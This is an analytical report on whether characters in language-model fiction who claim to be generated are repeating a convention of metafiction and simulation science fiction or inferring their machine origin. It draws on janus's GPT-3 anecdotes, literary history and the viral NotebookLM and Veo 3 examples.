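# Fictional Characters That Say They Are Generated: Learned Convention or Real Inference

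## How a language model writes a character, and the question this raises

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from an enormous body of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. When such a model writes fiction, a character occasionally says that someone invented her, that her world is a simulation, or, correctly, that a machine is producing her words. Human authors have had their characters say the same things for a very long time, and the models learned to write partly from those authors. A character may therefore talk this way because characters in certain kinds of story do, or because something in the text is evidence that a model is producing it. The way a model produces text makes it hard to tell from the remark which of the two has happened.

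### Drawing one token at a time

Models work with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network takes in a sequence of tokens, called the *context*, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities form a conditional distribution, P(next token | context). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), a paper on how to describe chatbots without treating them as people, describes the task as finding which tokens are most likely to come next, assuming that the context comes from the same distribution as the public text on the internet. Since the network only predicts at this stage, *predictor* is a fair name for it.

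To turn the predictor's distribution into text, a small program draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the context. The predictor then computes new probabilities for the longer context, and the program draws again. This can continue for any number of pages.

Suppose a story opens in London in 1880, and the context ends with the words "She opened her bag and took out a". The predictor gives "letter" 60 percent, "fan" 39 percent and "phone" 1 percent. In about ninety-nine draws out of a hundred, the story stays in its period. In the remaining one, the lady takes out a phone, though nobody decided that she should. The word "phone" is now part of the context, like the words before it. A plain predictor receives only a sequence of tokens, with no labels showing which ones a person typed and which ones were drawn, so it must now continue a Victorian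 story in which a lady has a phone.

The *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "phone" is drawn about once in 5,000 times, and at 2 about once in 15. As T approaches 0, the probability of drawing the likeliest token, "letter", approaches one.

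A *base model* is a model that has learned only to predict text, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or more questions, because documents continue in both ways. According to the *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, engineers make a chatbot by first prompting a base model to write the part of a chatbot, then rewarding and punishing its outputs until that persona becomes the default. The second stage is called *post-training*. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the training makes the well-rated kinds more likely.

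Post-training changes the probabilities themselves, whatever the temperature. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, where he compares an older version of GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version that had gone through training on human feedback. Prompts for a random number drew varied replies from the older version. InstructGPT, at the same temperature, kept coming back to 63. (Alexander put the model's probability for 63 at 36 percent and said that it came up more often than that. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that at temperature 1 the two figures ought to agree.)

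### The predictor and the character

"Simulators", a September 2022 essay, is an influential early statement of the difference between a model and the people in its stories. Its author, who writes as janus, worked at the AI alignment startup Conjecture and had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3. *Janus' simulators* (Alexander, 2023) retells the argument for general readers. Earlier writers on AI risk had imagined an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions, and GPT-3 fitted none of these. Calling it an agent whose goal is to complete text would be like calling physics an agent whose goal is for things to follow physical law. Janus proposed thinking of GPT as a *simulator*, something like the laws of physics for text, and of the people who appear in the text as things that happen under those laws. Janus calls these people *simulacra*,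 but this report calls them *characters*.

Distinguishing the network from the character resolves some puzzles. One network can write a murderer and a detective in the same scene, and it makes little sense to ask which of them it sides with. A character can be stupid, or lie, or be certain that the year is 1880, and none of this has to be true of the network that writes the lines. The essay's use of the word "simulator" requires only that the text develops step by step, with learned probabilities governing each step. The word can mislead if taken to mean that a miniature London is running inside the network.

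In a November 2023 *Nature* paper, Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an actor playing a role. Its hidden prompt works like the opening of a play script, with a description of the scene and some sample dialogue, and the model continues the part in whatever way the description makes plausible. They then say that an improviser is a closer match than an actor who has studied the part before going on stage, because the model has no part fixed in advance.

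Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it. Unless the chatbot keeps hidden notes, it never settles on an object, and each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. If the person asks at the end what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the answers. The researchers argue that characters work the same way. At any point, the text so far is compatible with many characters, the model's probabilities are spread over all of them (a "superposition" in the paper's terms), and each new sentence rules some out.

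On this view, the predictor has no beliefs or goals of its own, and there is no true voice behind the parts it plays. The paper makes this claim only about base models. After post-training, it says, the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down, and nearly every model the public now uses has been post-trained.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that a model will say it is a machine learning model if training rewards that, and will say it is Darth Vader if training rewards that instead. The first statement is true, so a listener may mistake it for knowledge, but the same process produced both. I think this is too quick as a general claim about knowledge, because a true statement that training rewarded can also rest on evidence. Still, because of that training, a chatbot's "I am an AI" is very little evidence that it knows what it is. Fiction from a base model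 is a better place to look, since nobody rewarded its characters for saying such things.

### A phone in a Victorian story

Astral Codex Ten gives a second-hand account of one such case, from janus's work with GPT-3. With the right prompts, GPT-3 wrote stories in which the characters gradually began to suspect that they were characters. This happened most often after GPT-3 made a mistake, such as having a character in a Victorian story take out her cell phone. The characters then talked about the inconsistencies in their world and wondered whether it was a dream or a simulation.

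This is an anecdote about GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Alexander prints no transcript of the phone scene and does not report how many stories took this turn, either after a mistake or without one. He does quote another story at length, a continuation of Harry Potter fan fiction in which a professor lectures on enchanted books and on spirits that exist only on the page. Alexander calls this story a "rigged demo". Janus wrote it with Loom, a tool that offers several continuations at each point and lets the user choose, and Alexander then picked out the best passages.

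Choosing among continuations matters more than it may seem, because each pick out of four adds two bits of information, and fifty picks add a hundred bits from a person with a taste for this sort of scene. Another commenter argued that the branches the user explored and discarded should count too. According to the *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, janus used Loom to drive stories into dreamy incoherence and then let that incoherence shape what came next, until the characters openly asked whether an incoherent AI was simulating them. The characters were right that an AI was simulating them, but a human had steered them towards the question.

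*Situational awareness example* (Chakrabarti, 2023) also reports such scenes, in rough notes from sessions with code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI base model, during a research programme called AI Safety Camp. Chakrabarti writes that the remark turns up in a wide variety of conversations with base models, often after oddities have piled up in the text. A mention of *The Matrix* in the prompt could be enough to provoke it. The characters would usually say that they were in a simulation and then drift to another subject. Chakrabarti calls his observations "weak hunches", and he knew of janus's suggestion about the phone, so his notes are better evidence that the pattern exists than of what causes it.

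### Two explanations of the same scene

Suppose the phone scene happened as janus described it. Alexander explains it by saying that GPT-3 continues the text as if a human had written it. A human who puts a phone in a Victorian lady's hand is usually writing a story in which she has travelled in time, is dreaming, or lives in a simulated London. The phone therefore makes those genres more likely and a plain historical novel less likely. Characters in such stories notice what is wrong with their world and talk about it, so GPT-3 gives them such lines.

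On this account, the characters' question is a standard part of the new genre, much as a corpse is in a detective novel. Chakrabarti finds the result unsurprising for a similar reason, since the training text contains many works about simulated worlds, from *The Matrix* and Fassbinder's television film *World on a Wire* to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that our own world may be simulated. A *convention* is a pattern that recurs in a genre and that a predictor can reproduce because the pattern appeared often in its training text.

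In the other explanation, the mistake is weak evidence that a machine is producing the text. Hardly any novelist accidentally puts a phone in a story set in 1880, but random sampling from a predictor will do so at some steady rate. If the predictor has learned something about machine-written text, a stray phone can raise the probability it gives to a machine source, which makes a line in which a character suspects a machine more likely. GPT-3 had at least some material to learn this from, because its training text included discussions of its predecessor, GPT-2. Alexander reports that GPT-3 sometimes followed a run of repeated sentences with a remark about language models. A claim that arises from evidence that a model is producing the text is an *inference of being generated*.

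The wording of the anecdote fits the first explanation a little better, because "Is this a dream?" is a natural question in a fantasy story but an odd conclusion to draw from signs of machine writing. But the characters are Victorians, who have no words for a language model, and "dream" may be the closest thing they could plausibly say. Both explanations could also contribute to the probability of a single line, and how much each contributes can be calculated from stated assumptions.

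When a character says that it is generated, does the claim repeat a convention, or does it depend on evidence about where the text comes from? Closer reading of the scene will not settle this, because either process can produce the same words, such as "Are we in a simulation?" The truth of the claim does not settle it either, since a character in a sampled story who says that a machine is writing her is right even if the line derives from a film. Her arguments for the claim do not help much. She may point to a phone in the scene, observe that nobody had such a device in 1880, and conclude that her world is false. But characters in fiction argue this way, and a predictor that has learned the genre has also learned the argument.

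Adding or removing signs of machine writing, while keeping the genre the same, should change the probability of the line if it comes from the evidence, but not if it comes from the genre alone. A single transcript cannot show whether the probability would change, because it records only one sample from one set of circumstances.

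## Characters who know they are fictional, in the texts models learn from

If a sampled character is repeating a convention when she says she is invented, the model's training text must contain enough such characters for the model to learn when the line comes and what happens next. Human writers have created plenty of them, but almost none infers from her own sentences that a machine is writing her. A sampled line that departs from the human pattern is therefore harder to explain as repetition.

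### Fourth walls and narrative levels

A room on a conventional stage has three walls, and the actors behave as if a fourth stood between them and the audience. An actor who speaks to the audience *breaks the fourth wall*, and critics now use the phrase for novels, films and games as well.

*Metafiction* is fiction that draws attention to its being fiction. Robert Scholes and William Gass introduced the word in essays of 1970, and the critic Patricia Waugh later defined it as fiction that "self-consciously reflects upon its own structure as language". The practice is as old as Western storytelling. In their encyclopedia entry *Metanarration and Metafiction*, Neumann and Nünning distinguish metafiction from *metanarration*, in which a narrator comments on the act of telling. A narrator who apologises for a digression, for example, doesn't reveal whether the story is invented, since the writer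 of a true memoir could make the same apology.

Neumann and Nünning also describe the literary scholar Werner Wolf's distinction between explicit and implicit metafiction. Metafiction is explicit when a narrator or character remarks that the story is made up, and implicit when contradictions or wildly implausible events break the illusion without comment. The Victorian lady's phone, read as an author's device, would be implicit metafiction until the characters began to discuss it.

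*Metalepsis*, in the sense the French theorist Gérard Genette gave the word in 1972, occurs when a narrator, reader or character crosses the boundary between the world in which a story is told and the world the story is about. Pier, in *Metalepsis* (2016), reports a widely used division by Marie-Laure Ryan. In *rhetorical* metalepsis, someone glances or speaks across the boundary for a few sentences, and the boundary then closes again. In *ontological* metalepsis, the worlds mix, as in a Julio Cortázar story where a character in a novel very nearly kills the man who is reading it. The crossing can go down into the story or up out of it. George Eliot's narrator in *Adam Bede* crosses downward when she invites the reader to come along to a clergyman's study. A character who talks about her author crosses upward, and only an upward crossing can contain a claim of being generated.

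One typology of such devices has forty-one subtypes, but according to Pier, scholars have largely neglected where in a story metalepsis occurs and how often. A predictor's probabilities depend on both. Without these statistics, an account of the cues and timing that a predictor might learn has to start from individual works.

### Narrators who speak to the reader

The narrator of Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy*, which began to appear in 1759, addresses his readers as "Sir" and "Madam" from the opening chapters. He advises incurious readers to skip the rest of a chapter, writes "Shut the door", and then turns to the night of his conception. A lady breaks in to ask what his father was doing all December, January and February, and Tristram replies that he had sciatica. He expects his slight acquaintance with the reader to end in friendship. Charlotte Brontë's Jane Eyre addresses her reader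 less often, most famously in "Reader, I married him", which opens the last chapter.

Tristram and Jane both present themselves as real people writing about their own lives, so in Neumann and Nünning's terms these remarks are metanarration, which can make a narrator seem more real. The usual cue for addressing the reader is a first-person narrator with a confiding manner. The address can come almost anywhere, often at a turn in the story or the start of a chapter, and the story then continues as before. A predictor can learn from this that a speaker inside a book may talk to a "you" outside it without surprising anyone in the book. So when a sampled character says "you, reading this", no special explanation is needed.

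### Characters who have an author

In Luigi Pirandello's play *Six Characters in Search of an Author*, first performed in 1921, a theatre company is rehearsing a comedy by Pirandello when a family of six walks in. The Father explains that they are looking for an author because the one who created them would not or could not finish the work they belonged to. The manager takes them for mad and the actors laugh. Instead of trying to prove his claim, the Father argues that a character is more alive than a living person, because characters like Sancho Panza outlive their writers. Within minutes the family is quarrelling over an old scandal, and the manager, who had ordered them out, wants to hear the rest.

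The cue in this case is the setting, a stage in the middle of a rehearsal, where people are already thinking about invented characters. The characters say they are fictional almost as soon as they appear. They use the language of authorship ("the author who created us"), and the others respond with disbelief, laughter and a charge of madness before they become interested. Pirandello's own essay on the play, published by the *Virginia Quarterly Review* as *Why and How He Wrote “Six Characters in Search of an Author”*, says that he saw no meaning in these characters and tried to push them aside, but they were already living a life of their own. Authors often talk about their work like this, so a model can also learn the idea of a character who escapes the writer's control from essays and interviews.

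Miguel de Unamuno had staged the confrontation itself seven years earlier, in the novel *Niebla* ("Mist"). Its hero, Augusto Pérez, has lost his fiancée to another man and is thinking of suicide, so he travels to Salamanca to consult Unamuno, who has written on the subject. Unamuno, a character in his own book, tells Augusto that he cannot kill himself because he exists only in the imagination of his author and readers. To prove it, he recites private details of Augusto's life. Augusto answers that perhaps Unamuno is the one who does not exist and is only a pretext for bringing Augusto's story into the world. Unamuno loses his temper and decides that Augusto must die. Augusto begs for his life, and when Unamuno refuses, he warns that Unamuno and his readers will die too. Augusto then goes home, eats an enormous supper and dies.

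A language model could learn a whole scene from Augusto's story, with its events in order: a crisis, a visit, the revelation, denial, an argument about which of the two is real, a plea and a death. Augusto's retort, that the other may be the fictional one, is the easiest part to reuse in other stories. Genette thought metalepsis was troubling because it hints that "you and I" may belong to some narrative too, and a character who turns the question on the person at the keyboard is following Augusto's example.

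Augusto learns from his author that he is fictional, and the six characters have always known that they are. Muriel Spark's *The Comforters* (1957) is one of the exceptions, because its heroine, Caroline Rose, infers it from evidence about how her story is being written. She hears a typewriter and a chorus of voices that repeat her thoughts in the past tense, as a narrator would. The people around her worry about her mind, but she correctly concludes that somebody is putting her into a novel.

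Philosophers of fiction usually separate statements that are true within a story from statements that are true about it. It is true within *Frankenstein* that Victor Frankenstein made the monster, but true only about the novel that Mary Shelley did. Rouille (2025), in *Varieties of metafictions*, argues that an overlap between the two kinds of truth is characteristic of metafiction, and uses Spark's novel as an example. "Caroline Rose is a fictional character" is true both within that novel and about it.

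When a model writes the story, a character who says she is fictional is right both within the story and outside it. If she adds that a novelist is writing her, that may be true within the story but is false outside it. A model repeating what it learned from this tradition would tend to make that mistake, because the maker in these stories is a human author. Stories about computer-simulated people do name machines as makers, so a character who says a machine made her may only be repeating a different convention. A more specific remark, such as one about how the text was sampled, would be needed to go beyond both conventions.

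### Jokes, games, case files and role-play

Comic characters can know they are fictional without any explanation, and audiences accept it. The hero of the *Deadpool* films (2016–2024) talks to the audience and makes jokes about Ryan Reynolds, who plays him. Some fans call this breaking the *fifth wall*. Escouflaire's *Unintentionally Breaking the Fifth Wall* uses the term for moments when a character refers to the actor's life or to the people behind the camera. In *Deadpool & Wolverine* (2024), the hero jokes about Hugh Jackman's age and his return to a part he had supposedly given up. A lull or a cliché is enough to prompt such a joke, and the plot then resumes.

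These jokes are accurate. Reynolds does play Deadpool, and the line is funny because the audience knows that. Jokes of this kind can name whoever made the work, and a model that has learned the pattern could use the name of an AI company. The result would look like striking self-knowledge, but the model would need to know only the joke and a fact about the world.

*Doki Doki Literature Club* (2017) is a computer game that begins as a cheerful school romance. After one of the girls dies, the game restarts with garbled text and distorted pictures. Monika, the president of the club, reveals that she knows she is in a game and has been tampering with the other girls' files. She addresses the player directly instead of the player's character. The story continues only when the player finds Monika's file on the computer and deletes it. Her knowledge that she is in a game comes with the presidency,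 and the girl who succeeds her has it too.

Models' training data probably includes scripts of this game, fan wikis about it and transcripts of people playing it. As in the story of the Victorian phone, the text goes wrong first, and then a character speaks about the artificial world. A model could learn this sequence as a plot in which garbled text is the cue for a self-aware character.

The SCP Foundation, a horror website with many contributors, consists of mock case files from a secret organisation. Some files warn that reading them is dangerous. In others, the organisation's researchers investigate and find that horror writers are inventing their world. Like Caroline Rose, they reason from evidence and find human makers. An official format with blacked-out passages is a strong cue for this kind of writing, so a model asked for a secret document may write this way even if the prompt doesn't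 mention self-awareness.

Written role-play has its own convention for stepping out of the story. Two people on a forum or in a chat take turns writing a scene, each as a character. When one of them needs to speak as herself, she puts the remark in double brackets or labels it "OOC", for *out of character*. She may apologise for a slow reply, ask where the plot is going or say that she has to leave for dinner. Players usually do this after a misunderstanding, an inconsistency or a pause, and resume the scene once they have settled the matter. Because the out-of-character remarks in these logs come from real people, a model that continues such a log can write a remark as if it came from a human player, even though there is no such person.

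### How much fiction the models have read

Estimates of how much fiction is in training text are rough. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) reports Alex Reisner's finding, published in *The Atlantic*, that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction, which is more than 50,000 works. Meta put books at only 4.5 percent of LLaMA's training text, so published fiction made up around 1.5 percent of the total if novels are about as long as other books. Reisner's figure leaves out fan fiction, film scripts, game wikis and role-play logs, which reach the models through web pages.

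Novels made up a larger share of the training data for earlier models. The first GPT learned from BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand novels with a lot of romance and fantasy, and Google's BERT learned from BookCorpus and Wikipedia. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. To measure what the novels contributed, Roland and So trained two copies of BERT on two billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and half a billion words of fiction.

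On novels that neither copy had seen, the copy trained partly on fiction correctly guessed 66 percent of the hidden words, compared with 54 percent for the Wikipedia copy. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the fiction copy was slightly worse overall, at 63 percent to 65, but consistently better on a few dozen words, including "you", "she", "know", "want" and "could". Roland and So then had both copies generate sentences. The Wikipedia copy produced election dates and chart positions. About half of the fiction copy's sentences contained dialogue. In one, a speaker breaks off to repeat what he has just heard ("wait. our man died?"), which Roland and So read as a character revising his beliefs about his world.

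This matters for the phone scene because it suggests that characters who notice something odd and question each other about it come from ordinary romances and thrillers as well as from metafiction. The evidence is thin, though, because BERT is very small by current standards, the sample was fifty generated sentences, and the researchers interpreted them themselves.

In 2023 a group that included David Bamman, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested GPT-4's memory of particular books by hiding a name in short passages from several hundred works of fiction and asking the model to restore it. GPT-4 did best on out-of-copyright classics and on science fiction and fantasy. Web pages quote these books most, so the test partly measures how famous a book is. A failure does not prove that a book was missing from the training data, and a model can learn the conventions of a genre without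 being able to recite any one book. Neither Reisner's count nor the Berkeley test separates metafiction from other fiction, so neither provides an estimate of how many characters a model has seen say they are fictional.

### Chatbots that step out of the story by accident

In Genette's metalepsis, an author deliberately crosses the boundary between narrative levels for effect. Escouflaire extends the idea to unplanned crossings in stories that people write or play with the help of AI. His paper argues a position from collected examples and does not count how often such crossings happen.

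Several of Escouflaire's examples come from Mantella, a 2023 add-on for the fantasy game *Skyrim* that lets players talk aloud to villagers voiced by a language model. Players soon reported villagers who mentioned that they were AI. In one recording, a villager named Sjorvar says that his favourite games are the *Elder Scrolls* series, to which *Skyrim* belongs. In another, a villager asks a French player why he has come to chat "if I'm just a video game character". These remarks come close to claims of being generated, but neither is good evidence of inference. Escouflaire says that the player in the first recording managed to force the remark, and the "if" in the second suggests that the villager was answering something the player had just said. Mantella also ran on post-trained models such as GPT-4o, whose training as assistants equips them to talk about games and about being an AI.

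Users of Character.ai, a site for chatting with bots that play fictional or historical people, have also reported the opposite mistake. *Social Chatbots and Character* (Bell, 2026) examined the 21 frequently asked questions on the company's website. In one, users asked whether people were watching their chats, because their character had started "speaking as if it were a real person behind the keyboard". Out-of-character notes in the training text would explain this, but that is conjecture, because Bell does not print the messages or trace them to any training data. If a bot did claim to be a human typist, it cannot have inferred this from signs of machine writing, because those signs would suggest that it was not human.

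The closest match to janus's anecdote is a Reddit post from April 2024 that Escouflaire quotes. A Character.ai user was role-playing in the Victorian era when the bot's character pulled out a flip phone. In another game, set in the 1960s, one character told another to "look up" a word. So the slip that janus described happens to other people and with other models. The post mentions no character becoming suspicious, but the user noticed and asked whether anyone else had seen something similar. Bell quotes another user, annoyed by characters whose personalities kept changing, who felt as if they were "actually talking to a chatbot".

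Complaints like these are public web pages, so later models may train on them. They are nonfiction, and they link an anachronism or a sudden change of personality directly to a machine. A model that had learned from enough of them would have a reason to treat the phone as a sign that a chatbot is writing, which it could not have learned from novels about time travellers.

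## Stories in which simulated people discover what they are

Muriel Spark's Caroline Rose deduces that she is in a novel. Characters who reason this way are rare in metafiction but common in science fiction about artificial worlds. The character notices something wrong, begins to suspect the world itself, tests her suspicion, finds proof, and decides what to do about it. This sequence is the *discovery script*, and a predictor that has learned it can write a character who appears to work out her own nature step by step.

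### From the first anomaly to the proof

Frederik Pohl's *The Tunnel Under the World* (1955), a story in the magazine *Galaxy*, uses nearly the whole script. Guy Burckhardt wakes screaming on 15 June from a dream of an explosion, and his wife has had a similar dream. Small anomalies follow. A stranger is working at the cigar stand and pushing an unfamiliar brand. Commercials in the lift advertise products Burckhardt has never heard of, and his boss is missing on the day the tax returns are due. A man called Swanson greets him with desperate recognition, then walks away disappointed. Each anomaly could have an innocent explanation, and Burckhardt doesn't yet suspect his town.

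Burckhardt begins to discover what he is when he finds metal under the floor of his cellar. He falls asleep down there, and the next morning it is 15 June again for everybody else. He and Swanson follow a tunnel under the town to the people in charge. The explosion really happened, and it killed the whole town. An advertiser named Dorchin has copied the dead into tiny robots, put them in a model town on a tabletop, and now tests his campaigns on them by repeating 15 June. Burckhardt is one of the robots, and Dorchin's staff can make him forget what he has found. *Galaxy* gave some of this away in a joke printed above the story, which suggested using a mechanic's kit instead of pinching yourself to find out whether you are dreaming.

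Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) is also about a town built for market research, but this one exists inside a computer. Douglas Hall helps run the electronic city, whose inhabitants stand in for real people in opinion polls. A colleague vanishes, and soon only Hall remembers him. Driving out of town one night, Hall finds that the road and the countryside end. Because he builds simulated worlds for a living, he realizes much faster than Burckhardt did that his own world is a simulation run by someone in a world above.

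Rainer Werner Fassbinder's *World on a Wire* (1973) and Josef Rusnak's *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999) both adapt Galouye's novel. Rusnak's film turns the road into a deliberate test, which is to drive somewhere you would never normally go, ignoring signs and barriers. Hall tries it, and the landscape gives way to bare green lines.

In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham wakes up and soon realises that he is a Copy, software made from a scan of a human brain, because he remembers planning the scan. He tries to shut himself down and finds that the original Durham has removed the option. The original then experiments on him by having him count to ten while the computer calculates his mental states in different ways. The Copy notices no difference when the computer uses larger and larger time steps, calculates the states out of order, or splits the work into fragments on machines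 scattered around the world.

Egan's experiment shows that the other stories assume the makers will leave traces. Burckhardt and Hall find out what they are because their makers were careless, but a simulated person whose makers leave no trace can reason only from memory. Similarly, a character in a sampled story can use what happens inside the computer as evidence only if it affects the text.

*Free Guy* (2021) is a comedy about a bank teller who is a background figure in a violent online game. Guy puts on a player's sunglasses and sees the game's floating symbols for the first time, and a player later explains what he is. In despair, he goes to his best friend, a security guard, who tells him that helping a friend through a bad time is real even if neither of them is. By the end, the background figures have gone on strike. Characters' reactions to the discovery vary far more than the earlier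 steps of these stories. Hall escapes to the world above, and Durham's Copy wants to die. A predictor that has reached the point of proof therefore has several familiar ways to continue.

In Victor Pelevin's novel *T* (2009), as in Unamuno's *Niebla*, the maker appears in person. Count T., an action hero loosely based on Tolstoy, is trying to reach a monastery when a man named Ariel tells him that a team of hired writers is producing him, with different specialists for different kinds of scene. When the team's commercial plans change, the kind of book T. is in changes too. In an online discussion about characters inside language models, one commenter likened T. to a character who slowly understands that he is the output of something like a language model. The comparison partly fits, because T. has no single author with a settled intention and his world switches abruptly between genres as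 a result. But Pelevin's writers are people, and T. knows about them because one of them tells him, so a character who had learned only from T.'s story would suspect a team of human writers.

### A recital that contains an argument

Pirandello's Father offers no evidence that he is a character, but people in discovery stories argue from what has happened to them, often well. Hall reasons roughly that real roads continue whether or not anybody is driving on them, while a simulation only has to include the places its inhabitants will see. The road he is on stops at a point where hardly anyone would go, so he concludes that the world is probably a simulation. A predictor can reproduce these steps in the right order, as it can a detective's explanation of a crime, so even a recited script can have the form of an inference.

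In a human-written story, the author invents evidence to fit a conclusion already chosen. Galouye cut off the road because he had already decided that Hall's world was simulated. In a real inference, the reasoner reaches the conclusion because of the evidence, but the two look alike on the page.

Sampling makes this harder still, because a predictor has no finished plot to work back from. It may produce an anomaly as the opening of a discovery story already under way, or the anomaly may be an unlucky draw, like the Victorian lady's phone. In the second case, the character's suspicion does depend on a sampling error, even if the predictor is only following the genre from then on. Removing the phone would make her question less likely whether it came from convention or from inference, so a test has to check what the anomaly is evidence of. Metal under a cellar floor, for example, is a good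 reason to suspect Dorchin but a poor reason to suspect a language model.

Some anomalies would fit both the suspicion of being simulated and the suspicion of being generated text. Burckhardt's day repeats, and so do sentences when a base model gets stuck in a loop. Hall's colleague disappears from everyone's memory, which is roughly what happens to a minor character when a story grows longer than the model's context. A character who remarks that nobody remembers her brother could be describing a real fault in the generated text, or could equally be imitating Galouye.

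### How the script gets in through the prompt

A user can put some or all of the script into the prompt. Chakrabarti's sessions with code-davinci-002, in *Situational awareness example*, include two prompts that supply different amounts of it. In one, Trurl and Klapaucius, the robot inventors of Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*, announce that they are simulated and wonder what mischief might probe the simulation's edges. The anomaly, the suspicion and the proof had therefore already happened, and the model only had to write the reaction. In one continuation, the inventors agree on a suicide mission against the simulation. In another, they propose to work out how it functions and find a way to escape. Chakrabarti suspected that a third, which ends in a long passage of mock physics, mostly echoed Lem.

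Chakrabarti's other prompt never mentions simulation. In it, two characters named after aliens in a Vernor Vinge novel discuss a lawsuit in which beings from the future sue the people who designed the AI that destroyed life on Earth. In one branch of the continuation, the characters worked out that they were in a simulation and argued about the AI's reasons for running it. This looks more like a discovery, although the prompt had supplied an AI, a science-fiction cast and a taste for philosophical banter. Chakrabarti also found the realisation relatively easy to elicit with characters from obscure corners of the genre. A prompt that never mentions simulation may therefore still not be neutral.

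A prompt can also set up the script without the audience knowing, because people usually share the output without the prompt. Millions of people may have come across the podcast hosts of 2024 and the video characters of 2025 in this way.

### The podcast hosts who "learned" that they were AI

NotebookLM is a Google product that answers questions about documents a user uploads. In September 2024 it could also turn them into a "deep dive", a chatty podcast episode with two hosts and lifelike voices. In one episode that spread widely that month, the hosts have just found out that they are AI programs. One of them has tried to call his wife and found that the number did not exist. Axios' *Google's AI podcast hosts draw crowds* (2024) describes the input as a request to play human hosts who have just learned they are AI and are about to lose their jobs.

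Willison (2024), in *NotebookLM’s automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective*, quotes a more exact account from the Reddit user Lawncareguy85, who posted the recording. The hosts had always insisted on being human, and Lawncareguy85 concluded that a hidden prompt told them to. Only text that mentioned the "deep dive" podcast itself seemed to change how they behaved. So Lawncareguy85 uploaded a note from the "show producers". According to the note, the year was 2034, this was the final episode after ten years, the hosts had been AI all along, and the producers were about to deactivate them. (Neowin's *AI hosts spiral into existential crisis after "learning" they are not human* credits the recording to someone named Moore, but describes the same kind of one-page production notes.)

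The note therefore supplied the proof and the threat. Lawncareguy85's summary of it mentions no wife and no phone call. If the full note had neither, then Gemini 1.5, the language model that wrote the hosts' script, added a test in which the host calls his wife, whose existence would show that his life was real. Such a test is a standard step in discovery stories, although here it comes after the revelation. Nobody carried out the test, since there was no phone, and the model wrote both the call and its result as parts of the same story.

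The distress in the host's voice has a similar explanation. Willison quotes Steven Johnson of Google, who said the system drafts an outline, expands it into a script, criticises and revises the script, and finally adds "disfluencies", the pauses, repetitions and stray "likes" of ordinary speech. The host's stumble over "I tried calling my wife" probably comes from this last stage.

The reaction was also rare. *When you discover you're not real* (2024), a post on the community site MetaFilter, quotes the maker as saying that the hosts took the note to be about themselves only once and otherwise discussed it as a "fictional scenario" about some other podcast. The recording that spread was therefore a selected sample, like janus's best GPT-3 passages.

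Willison then gave NotebookLM his own article, which named the model behind the hosts, described how Google produces the audio, and quoted the scene with the wife. The hosts found the story hilarious and a little sad, and talked about the AI hosts as if they were other people. They remarked that the production process was a lot like their own show's. They closed by advising listeners to ask whether a voice was a person or "just some really clever code".

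These hosts had far better evidence of what they were than a note from imaginary producers in 2034, and they never applied it to themselves. If Lawncareguy85 was right about the hidden prompt, that is unsurprising, because the system was playing human hosts and the article did not tell them to stop. The predictor may well have been able to connect the facts. With only two episodes to compare, it would be rash to say much more, but the hosts' claim seems to have depended on whether a document addressed them as AI, and hardly at all on how much it revealed about them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, praised the voices in the original clip and called its content "a word salad", according to IBTimes UK's *Fake Or Real?*

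### The video characters who talked about their prompts

Veo 3, which Google released in May 2025, makes eight-second video clips with synchronised speech from a written description. Within days, people were posting clips of characters who talk about prompts. The filmmaker Hashem Al-Ghaili made the best-known series, "Prompt Theory". Blockchain News' *AI Prompt Theory Video Goes Viral* describes its premise as AI-generated characters refusing to believe that they are AI-generated. Some of his characters do know that they are generated. Hybrid Horizons' *The Prompt Theory Phenomenon* quotes an old man who complains that his maker could have chosen any year for him and chose 2020. A woman in a hospital bed tells her maker that a different prompt could have made her happy.

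Veo users commonly write such lines themselves. Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Veo 3* advises them to specify a character's appearance, voice, actions and dialogue, and one of its sample prompts includes an old sailor's whole speech about the sea. *Google Veo 3 + ChatGPT*, from the newsletter AI for Real Life, prints the exact prompts behind a similar series. Its writer, Khalil, asked ChatGPT for a detailed video prompt about a young woman crying because a man had told her she was "just a prompt". ChatGPT added the camera movements, the lighting and the rain on the windows. The first version failed, so Khalil used a shorter one that gives the woman three seconds to say "He told me I was just a prompt" and about as long to add "And I loved him".

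Veo generated her face, voice and tears. Her claim to be generated was in the input word for word, so neither learned convention nor inference by Veo is needed to explain it. Al-Ghaili probably worked the same way, but Hybrid Horizons reports only what his characters say, not what he typed.

Other characters deny the claim. Cooper (2025), in *People left seriously disturbed after seeing clip from comedy show*, describes a montage from a different account, also made with Veo 3. A stand-up comedian mocks a girl who told him that people are made of prompts. A mob burns down its city while chanting "we're not prompts", and a judge sends someone to prison for twelve years for spreading the theory. All these people are wrong, while Khalil's weeping woman is right. Since the same model generated all of them, the difference in what they say is best explained by what the makers asked for.

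### Once the web held stories about language models

GPT-3 learned from text written in 2019 or earlier, which included very few stories in which a language model created the characters. A GPT-3 character who followed the usual discovery story would blame a programmer, an advertiser, an alien or a dream. If she had instead said that a language model was choosing her words one at a time, she would have departed from nearly every precedent, and convention would have been a weak explanation for her claim.

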